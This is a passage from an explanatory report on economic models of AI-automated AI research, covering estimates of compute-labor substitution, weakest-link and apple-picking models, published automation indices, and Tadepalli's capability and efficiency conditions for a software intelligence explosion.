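### Problems with the data

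Four companies are very few for this kind of estimate, and too few for clustered standard errors to be reliable. Almost everything in the data also trends in one direction. Companies bought far more compute after they learned that larger models work better, and they would have bought much of it even at constant prices. The raw-compute version treats the whole increase as a response to prices, which exaggerates σ.

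Prices may also respond to the companies' own demand. AI companies push up researchers' wages by competing for them, and Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, can charge more when demand is high. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used only the variation in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers could predict. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments. For frontier experiments, however, local wages predicted relative prices slightly too weakly to meet the usual threshold for relying on this method.

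The most serious problem is the guess that research compute is always a third of training compute. Both estimates would be biased if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it were constant at some other value. This matters most for the frontier-experiments version, because a fixed ratio makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

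They also argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, controlling for training compute should not change its estimate of σ. The estimate does change a lot, but this is only weak evidence against that version. Research compute in these data is just training compute divided by three, so the control removes most of what the equation is meant to explain.

Even perfect data from this period would come from companies that were adding compute faster than staff, whereas automation would add labor much faster than compute. A CES function assumes that σ is the same in both directions. One reader suggested in the forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that this assumption may be false, and that extra compute might always help while the gain from extra labor is capped.

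The data also count employees without adjusting for ability. The Forethought essay cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If AI systems doing research are smarter or faster than people, not just more numerous, an estimate based on headcount may understate what they can do with the same chips.

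### How much compute experiments use

Figures for how companies divide their compute are better, although they cover only short periods. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. Of the $5 billion total, about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

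Most of what OpenAI called training was therefore not final training, which helps explain why Whitfill and Wu's ratio looks so different.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of their released models:

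| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have already tested, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figure fits this but Z.ai's does not, and about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu also note that these figures are shares of spending. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation.

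The ratio also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its new flagship model was smaller than the previous model's. Whitfill and Wu's data end before this, but it shows how quickly the assumption of a constant ratio can become wrong.

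These shares affect labor's weight, though σ can't be inferred from them. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. If the rest of research spending is the $4.5 billion for compute other than final training runs, labor's share is only 13%. With σ = 1 and that weight, a hundredfold rise in AI labor would multiply research effort by 1.9, compared with 4.6 at a weight of one third. The true weight is probably higher than 13%, because salaries exclude the stock that AI companies give their staff.

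Compute won't stay fixed in practice either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Whether experiments have to be large

Davidson's main reply to the objection, which he also made with Eth, is that researchers can switch to smaller or less compute-intensive experiments as software improves. If the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, this reply works for any σ, not only in the Cobb-Douglas case. It fails if useful experiments must stay near the frontier, because better software then makes frontier models more capable without increasing the number of such experiments researchers can run. In the Forethought essay, Davidson estimates that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training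 compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

The past decade offers some evidence against a σ of zero. If the number of frontier experiments per company stayed constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume, then at σ = 0 the researchers OpenAI and Anthropic hired would have added nothing, and software progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Instead, progress stayed fast, and the companies kept hiring. Some of the new staff worked outside research, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did. A σ of 0.5 or 0.7 would fit this history better.

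A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* proposed a thought experiment in which a company has OpenAI's chips, but its employees think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. The company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI, so it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better labor stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiments view. But the stopping point need not be a coincidence, because a company that matches its hiring to its supply of chips would end up near the point where extra labor alone stops helping.

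### Measuring σ directly

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are now the most promising way to make progress. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and testing how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second experiment would directly test the assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but at frontier scale it needs as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organizations could do it. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the whole debate, and they still see some use for other evidence, such as whether most software advances come from the companies with the most compute.

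Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary the labor and experiment compute their teams receive. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would indicate whether σ is above or below 1. In a CES model with σ = 1, the gains from doubling each input separately multiply to the gain from doubling both. If a manager expects 1.2 times the progress with twice the researchers, 1.4 times with twice the compute and 2 times with both, the separate gains multiply to only 1.68, so σ is below 1. But the managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within a few percent, because if doubling both inputs doubles progress and the weights are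 equal, the separate gains multiply to 1.78 at σ = 0.5 and 2.12 at σ = 2. A trial with AI labor could avoid this difficulty, because a company could give one team a hundred times as many agents as another.

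## Weakest-link models of the research pipeline

Even with unlimited AI labor, research could be limited by scarce chips or by work that AI can't do. If agents write, run and debug every experiment but a few people still decide which experiments are worthwhile, their decisions limit how fast research can go. Weakest-link models divide research into complementary tasks and calculate how much the tasks left to people slow overall progress.

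The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the standard weakest-link model in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth. In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks. Tadepalli applies the same model to AI research, with compute in place of ordinary machines.

### The ceiling with unlimited AI labor

Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the amount of human labor and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1−α) of labor. A CES function combines all the tasks into research output:

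R = (α · a^ρ + (1−α) · (L/(1−α))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the AI labor on each automated task, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a^ρ shrinks to zero as AI labor grows without limit. The rest simplifies to the same ceiling as in Davidson's model:

R = L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With people alone, output would be L, so the second factor is the most that AI can multiply it by:

| Automated share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
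|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 100,000× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 10 billion× |

For a company that has automated 90% of its research, a σ of 0.5 instead of 0 raises the ceiling as much as automating nine tenths of the remaining tasks. At the same level of automation, going from GATE's σ of 0.61 to Davidson's 0.67 raises the ceiling from about 370 to 1,000. A company with 80% automation and a σ of 0.67 has a higher ceiling than one with 90% automation and a σ of 0.5, although it leaves twice as much work to people. Forecasters argue mostly about α, which companies can at least try to measure, but nobody has measured σ between the tasks of AI research.

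Getting near these ceilings takes an enormous amount of AI labor. With ten AI workers for every human and a σ of 0.5, the model gives about 11 times the output of humans alone, whether AI can do 90% of the tasks or 99%.

The formula also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over are equally useful on the tasks that remain. Someone who spent years speeding up code for chips may not be much good at choosing research directions. If nobody could switch tasks, the ceiling at 90% automation would fall from 100 to 10 when σ is 0.5, and automation wouldn't help at all when σ is 0.

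### What a fixed research budget could achieve

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a similar model for research in any field, from cancer drugs to software. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. As AI improves, the laboratory shifts its spending to wherever the money helps most.

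The ceiling has the same exponent as before, but the share of tasks left to people becomes a share of spending:

maximum speedup = (initial share of spending on tasks AI can't do)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is useful because spending is easier to observe than tasks are to count. Jones takes people's share of research spending to be two thirds, based on American and international statistics, and uses a σ of 0.5 in his main examples:

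| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Spending on other tasks | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do today | 5/6 | 1.44× |
| Everything machines do today | 2/3 | 2.25× |
| Also a quarter of what people do | 1/2 | 4× |
| Also 90% of what people do | 1/15 | 225× |

Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. However good AI is, it has to take over about half of people's tasks to speed up progress tenfold. Beyond that point, the productivity it needs falls quickly as it takes over more tasks. Machines have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of people's tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%. Range alone isn't enough either, because in his example, machines that took over every task but were only as productive as today's would speed up progress just 2.25 times.

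In AI research, the chips used for experiments play the role of microscopes. Suppose labor is a third of research spending, the weight Ho and Whitfill chose for OpenAI, and AI does all of that labor for free. If experiments still need as many chips as before, the formula gives a maximum speedup of 2.25 times, even after the company spends the saved salaries on more chips. Jones expects enormous gains from superintelligence in fields where nearly every task is cognitive, such as pure mathematics and software design. Whether AI research is one of those fields depends on how much experimentation it needs.

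Jones's evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes mainly from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median estimate was about 0.5, and σ appeared to be below 1 in every field. But the study compared teams of people with different members, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when machines take over some of the tasks. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

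His third argument is Amdahl's law, under which the speed of a system is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. A σ of 0.5 averages task outputs in the same way. But this argument points to a lower σ, because money in his model moves to the tasks that lag. After that shift, the result matches Amdahl's law only when σ is 0, and a σ of 0.5 makes the bottlenecks considerably weaker than the law implies.

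### The apple-picking model

Task models assume that research repeats the same tasks, so automating some of them speeds up progress permanently. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead assumes that researchers can find each improvement only once. An agent is like a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. It soon clears the lower branches, and then adding more robots of the same height doesn't help.

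Let z be the share of possible improvements that agents can reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds improvements. The share still undiscovered is

z · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−z) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can.

For example, suppose that agents can reach 60% of the improvements to some algorithm. People find improvements at a rate of 10% of those remaining per million dollars spent, and agents work ten times as fast on the improvements they can reach. A company should start by spending only on agents. After $2.6 million, they have found 93% of what they can reach, or 56% of the total, and the next dollar is better spent on people. People alone would have needed $8.1 million to find as many. However, agents alone can never pass 60%, while people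 alone would do so after $9.2 million.

When people take over again, progress returns to the old human pace, but from a better starting point. Each new generation of AI brings another jump. In the task model, by contrast, automating 60% of tasks can permanently raise research output 2.5-fold, even when σ is 0. If Cunningham and Shetty are right, a company that measures AI's contribution just after a release will overestimate how long the speedup lasts.

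Their evidence comes from attempts to optimize AI software. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. Muon, a new training method invented by people, saved 21% in one step. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each by rewriting slow code in standard ways. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, such as adjusted constants. Together, those 20 or so changes made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

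Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could add about a week of professional work to well-optimized software, and in another that they could add about a month. Running the agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the second run finds little that the first one missed.

Agents' abilities have been growing quickly, though. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold, so the original code must leave room for many easy improvements. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much agents could speed up code that experts have already optimized.

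The model also leaves out two ways agents could have a more lasting effect. Agents help people work faster, and they can find the new small improvements that a human discovery often makes possible. Muon, for instance, has settings that need tuning.

Progress in this model can become self-sustaining if better software gives the next generation of agents a longer reach. If finding another 1% of all possible improvements brings more than 1% of new ones within the next generation's reach, each generation gains more than the last. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current reach. Cunningham and Shetty guess that there are plenty in prompting and in the software around a model, where agents can test ideas cheaply, and fewer in pretraining, where it is expensive to find out whether a change works at scale. They describe the self-improvement model as a proof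 of concept.

### How much research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading (AL4) means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

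It isn't obvious which of these numbers to use for α, the automated share. With a σ of 0.5, an α of 26% gives a ceiling of 1.8 times the human-only output, and 90% gives a ceiling of 100 times. The model counts a task as automated only if it needs no human labor. By that standard α is zero, and the model implies that AI contributes nothing, which contradicts METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress considerably. Globaia, a website that summarizes METR's findings, says the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. A model in which each task is done either by people or by AI leaves out this kind of help, so the ceilings are a poor guide to what AI contributes today. They apply better to a future company that has fully handed over most tasks to AI.

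OpenAI reported that its agents needed human intervention on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). So an agent can count as successful on a task of that length and still use some of a researcher's time.

Both companies' figures are self-reported. Anthropic based its index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index also measures shares of work, and even a small share can delay everything else.

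### From the question to the training run

The evidence on individual steps is patchy and comes mostly from Anthropic, but it suggests which ones lag.

Choosing research questions is still mainly up to people. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. In November, METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

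AI does much better at designing experiments once someone has chosen the question. In an Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

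Coding is the most automated step. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint, which Anthropic calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

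Once the code works, running a well-specified experiment takes little human time. For instance, OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at most other work.

Results on debugging are mixed. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that can take experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

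Interpreting results and deciding what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is more informative than the level, because Anthropic chose moments when people went wrong, and winning half of these comparisons doesn't mean that a model's judgment equals a researcher's.

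The pipeline ends with a training run, which can take three months or more. AI can prepare the run faster and monitor it more closely, but it can't eliminate the wait for the run to finish.

### What longer horizons would fix

Some of these steps lag because agents lack autonomy. A bug that takes an expert several days to find may be beyond an agent that loses track of the task after a few hours. Longer task horizons should remove this kind of weak link.

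Longer task horizons would not necessarily improve an agent's judgment. An agent could work alone for a year on a pointless question. Most of the tasks behind METR's trend come with a clear goal and automatic scoring, so a model can get a longer horizon on them without getting better at choosing goals. For this reason, the AI Futures Model has a separate variable for research taste. Tadepalli's model converts the task horizon directly into an automated share, so it could overstate automation if judgment improves more slowly than the horizon.

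Longer horizons don't shorten waiting times either. If a training run takes half the time needed to develop a new generation of AI, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. Estimates of how much waiting limits progress differ widely. In its post on Mythos, Redwood Research disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood's own guess is about 5 times, and it thinks the AI Futures Model implies about 8.

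Under Amdahl's law, these estimates are closer than they look. Doubling the overall pace requires people to work 40 times faster if 51% of development time depends on how fast they work, and 5 times faster if 63% does. A difference of 12 percentage points, which nobody can currently measure, changes the required speedup by a factor of eight. Anthropic's recent acceleration fits the lower estimates better, because its progress roughly doubled in speed without a productivity gain close to 40-fold.

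### Reorganizing around the weak links

A company can change its pipeline. Anthropic argues that progress will keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good research taste, because most advances come from many small steps that AI can carry out. People could spend nearly all their time setting directions, and each would steer far more work than before.

The task model already includes that reallocation, which gives only a limited gain. If setting directions is 5% of the work and nothing can replace it, output can rise to at most 20 times the human-only level. Acceleration can continue only if the human share keeps shrinking or other work makes up for it.

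Other work can sometimes make up for a weak link. A researcher with excellent taste might choose the 20 best changes to a program, whereas Karpathy's agent found about 20 by trying 700. When tests need few resources, trying everything is a reasonable substitute for judgment. In the model, this corresponds to a higher σ. Companies could also use AI to check AI's work. Jones expects verification to become a separate task wherever one mistake can ruin a project, and suggests that AI's ability to check its own work may determine how many other tasks companies can hand over to it.

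Companies can work around waiting times too. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model through post-training instead of waiting for a new pretraining run, though they say it's unclear how far this can go. A company could also run more projects in parallel, but Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the gains depend on how quickly technology improves the ability to use so much research effort at once.

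Pretraining is probably the hardest part to reorganize. A full-scale test takes months and costs too much for agents to try 700 variations, so researchers need good judgment about what to test. METR's investigation, as Globaia summarizes it, found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". A company could shift more effort to post-training, where agents can test ideas quickly. This would speed up its progress for a while, but it would need post-training gains to continue until AI could also help choose what to try in pretraining.

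## Tadepalli's model of capability and efficiency

A software intelligence explosion needs AI that can do a growing share of research, and enough AI labor to do it. In October 2026 Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, combined the two requirements in one model. How fast the task horizon grows determines how fast AI takes over research tasks. The supply of AI labor grows as AI becomes more efficient to run. If either grows too slowly, the other can't make up for it.

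### Two margins

Tadepalli's model uses the weakest-link formula from the previous section, with a fixed human staff, L, and a fixed stock of inference compute. *Capability* is α, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is ν, the research output AI gets from one unit of inference compute on those tasks. If a new AI system writes better code with the same compute, only efficiency rises, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it with less compute.

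Multiplying efficiency by the stock of inference compute gives AI labor, X, measured in human researchers. If AI labor is spread evenly over the tasks it can do, and people over the rest, research output is

R = (α^(1/σ) · X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table gives research output as a multiple of what people would produce alone, with σ at 0.61, the value from GATE that Tadepalli also uses:

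| AI workers per person | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3× | 11× | 11× |
| 1,000 | 5.8× | 210× | 960× |
| 100,000 | 5.9× | 350× | 39,000× |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, having 10,000 times as many AI workers raises output only from 4.3 to 5.9, because the tasks left to people limit output. But with only ten AI workers per person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same AI labor has to cover more tasks. Past 91%, there is so little AI labor per task that some people do better to go back to tasks AI could do. Output then stays at 11, the combined labor of one person and ten AI workers.

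### The two-part condition

AI technology, A, improves according to the usual equation, in which dA/dt is proportional to R^λ · A^(1−β). Each 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks, 1−α, by μ%. In the long run, a 1% rise in A therefore raises research output by η% or by μ/(1−σ)%, whichever is smaller. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

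r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Tadepalli calls r_E the efficiency returns and r_C the capability returns. Nobody can observe the exponents directly, because A has no natural units. But if research input and technology both grew steadily in the past, the exponents cancel and leave growth rates:

r_E = g(ν) / g(R)

r_C = u / ((1−σ) · g(R))

Here g(ν) is the growth rate of efficiency, g(R) is the growth rate of research input, and u is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks. The efficiency returns are the r of earlier models, applied to running AI instead of training it. The capability returns measure how many times the ceiling on research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. (The ceiling is what the company could produce with unlimited AI labor.)

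The condition doesn't require AI to automate research completely. In this model α never reaches 1, and the outcome depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks. Even full automation wouldn't produce an explosion if efficiency returns were low, because research output can never exceed the combined labor of people and AI. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply several elasticities into a single condition, so a high value for one can offset a low value for another.

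### From task horizons to an automated share

Companies don't publish lists of which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings because the company published only totals. The paper estimates u from METR's time horizons instead.

The conversion assumes that an AI with horizon h can do every task shorter than h and no task longer than h. The automated share is then the share of all research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than h. For tasks above some length h₀, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, a distribution in which long tasks become rarer at a constant rate each time the length doubles:

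1 − α = F₀ · (h/h₀)^(−k)

F₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀, and k is the tail index. With k = 1.31, doubling the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, so AI takes over 60% of the remaining human work. Starting from 50% remaining, five doublings give:

| Horizon doublings | Human work left, k = 1.31 | Human work left, k = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
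| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 24% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 8.2% |

At the pace METR has measured since 2023, five doublings of the time horizon take about 22 months. If training compute were fixed, only the software-driven part of this growth would continue. Tadepalli estimates that part at 46%, so five doublings would take almost four years.

Tadepalli estimates the index of 0.52 from the same benchmark, fitting the tail to the 96 tasks in METR's suite whose lengths are based on people's completion times and leaving out the very short ones. The fit gives 0.52 when it starts from one-hour tasks, 0.73 from two hours and 1.31 from four hours, though only 15 tasks are longer than four hours. The longest measured task took people 18.5 hours. If longer tasks are missing because they are hard to test, the true tail is probably fatter and k is lower.

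The formula also gives a level of automation, which looks far too high. In METR's suite, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. At Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, the human-only share would be 0.74 · 3^(−1.31), or 18%, so AI could already do 82% of AI research in February 2026. Kwa's guess for January was 25% to 50%. The same tail implies that tasks of a work-month or more make up only 0.6% of research hours. Tadepalli's condition uses the rate of automation, not the level, so these figures don't directly change the result, but they do suggest that benchmark tasks are a poor sample of research work.

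### The baseline calculation

The calculation needs six inputs. Growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.92 means 2.5-fold growth.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, g(ν) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research input, g(R) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the 50% horizon, g(h) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
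| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The human-only share shrinks at the rate u = k · s · g(h), which gives

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

r_C = (1.31 · 0.46 · 1.93) / (0.39 · 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Both conditions therefore hold. Each doubling of cumulative research input multiplies efficiency by 2.1, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed for progress to sustain itself. It also cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research output elevenfold.

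### What the simulations found

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The median capability returns are 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the baseline values of k and σ are above the middle of their ranges. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either condition could fail.

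The 49% figure is the share of draws that end in an explosion, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of one. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, which are noisy and describe past AI development. Someone with the same knowledge of AI who chose other reasonable ranges would get a different percentage.

The comparison between the two returns is more reliable because both are divided by the growth of research input, which is hard to measure but cancels out. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

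Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone explains 45% of the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion. The other five inputs together explain 24%, and the rest comes from how efficiency growth combines with them. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### How scarce autonomy is

Horizon growth is necessary for an explosion in this model, but on these data it is probably not the limiting factor. With everything else at baseline, the horizon's doubling time could lengthen from 131 days to about 15 months before capability returns fell to 1, but a drop of only about 6% in efficiency growth would have the same effect. Tadepalli therefore suggests that regulators who want to slow AI progress could target efficiency before capability.

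In the simulations, learning the exact rate of horizon growth removes almost none of the uncertainty, partly because the range for that rate is narrow. The range covers the statistical error in METR's trend but not the possibility that horizons on real research grow more slowly, as Naam argues they do, at least at 80% success. The 15-month margin allows for a large slowdown, but not for horizons that stop growing.

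Autonomy also matters much more in the short run than the long-run condition suggests. Suppose that AI can do half of research tasks and a company has 1,000 AI workers per person. A hundredfold rise in efficiency would increase research output from 5.8 to 5.9 times the human level. Fewer than two doublings of the horizon would let AI do 90% of tasks and increase output to about 210 times the human level.

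Efficiency becomes the tighter limit only when the ceiling set by human tasks rises above the available AI labor. With k at 1.31 in this example, that takes a little over two doublings, or less than ten months at the recent pace. A company could therefore see research accelerate sharply for a while even if its efficiency returns were below 1. Autonomy would largely determine when that acceleration began, but whether it lasted would depend largely on efficiency.

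### Weak data on efficiency

The baseline for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten:

| What the estimate measures | Weight | Growth per year | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices at a fixed score | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
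| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on Transformers and older networks. Leaving it out, and keeping the other weights in proportion, would raise the efficiency returns to 1.26. Including it is reasonable because gains that need ever larger training runs may not continue when compute is fixed. But the simulations barely allow for the possibility that it is right, because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each estimate and ignores the disagreement between them. The range used for efficiency growth therefore stops at 0.42, which understates the uncertainty about the input that matters most.

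Only the price estimate concerns the cost of running AI, which is the input to Tadepalli's model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They used AI models whose weights anyone can download, because competition keeps profit margins on those low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They estimated that efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

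That result covers only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. Including every open-weight model gives an estimate of 0.85-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The restriction is sensible because a company would run its research on the best models available, and many other models are designed for something else, such as speed. Still, treating this estimate as zero progress would reduce the efficiency returns to 0.39.

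*The Price of Progress* offers mixed evidence on the cost of using AI for the harder work that research requires. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, though these figures partly reflect cheaper hardware and competition. But the cost of reaching record performance rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models use far more inference. Tadepalli's model assumes that a unit of compute is equally productive on every task AI can do. If newly automated tasks need much more compute than old ones, AI labor grows more slowly than the model implies.

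The measure of research input growth is also a problem. The baseline of 0.86 is the growth of staff at frontier companies, but the efficiency data come from open models and academic benchmarks that many other people worked on. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise the efficiency returns to 4.4, far above any value in the main comparison.

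Counting only people also becomes less accurate as AI does more of the research. The price data end in November 2025, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, so the data mostly predate it. But updating the efficiency figure with 2026 data while still counting only staff will overestimate the returns.

Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has improved over time. OpenAI has also asked other companies to do the same, so more data may follow. But perplexity also improves with more training compute, so it doesn't measure how much cheaper a given ability has become to run.

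### Benchmark tasks and a sharp threshold

Real agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping from 100% to zero at the horizon. For GPT-5, METR's fitted curve implies a 16% failure rate on tasks one eighth as long as the horizon. Tadepalli replies that requiring a higher success rate would lower the horizon without changing how fast it grows, because horizons at 50% and 80% success have had the same doubling time.

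That works if AI must reach some fixed success rate before a company hands it a task. If work instead counts as automated in proportion to AI's success, failures on short tasks matter too. With a success rate that declines as gradually with task length as GPT-5's, each doubling of the horizon would eventually remove only about 43% of the remaining work. The capability returns would then fall from 3.45 to about 2.1, which would still satisfy the condition.

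Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the time, an AI's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed. The usual model, which treats attempts as independent, predicts about 60%. This supports the idea that an AI either can or can't do a task, but human completion time doesn't fully determine which. They also warn that the relation between task length and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current suite, which take up to about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty could level off or rise steeply, and either would break the assumption that each doubling automates the same share of what remains.

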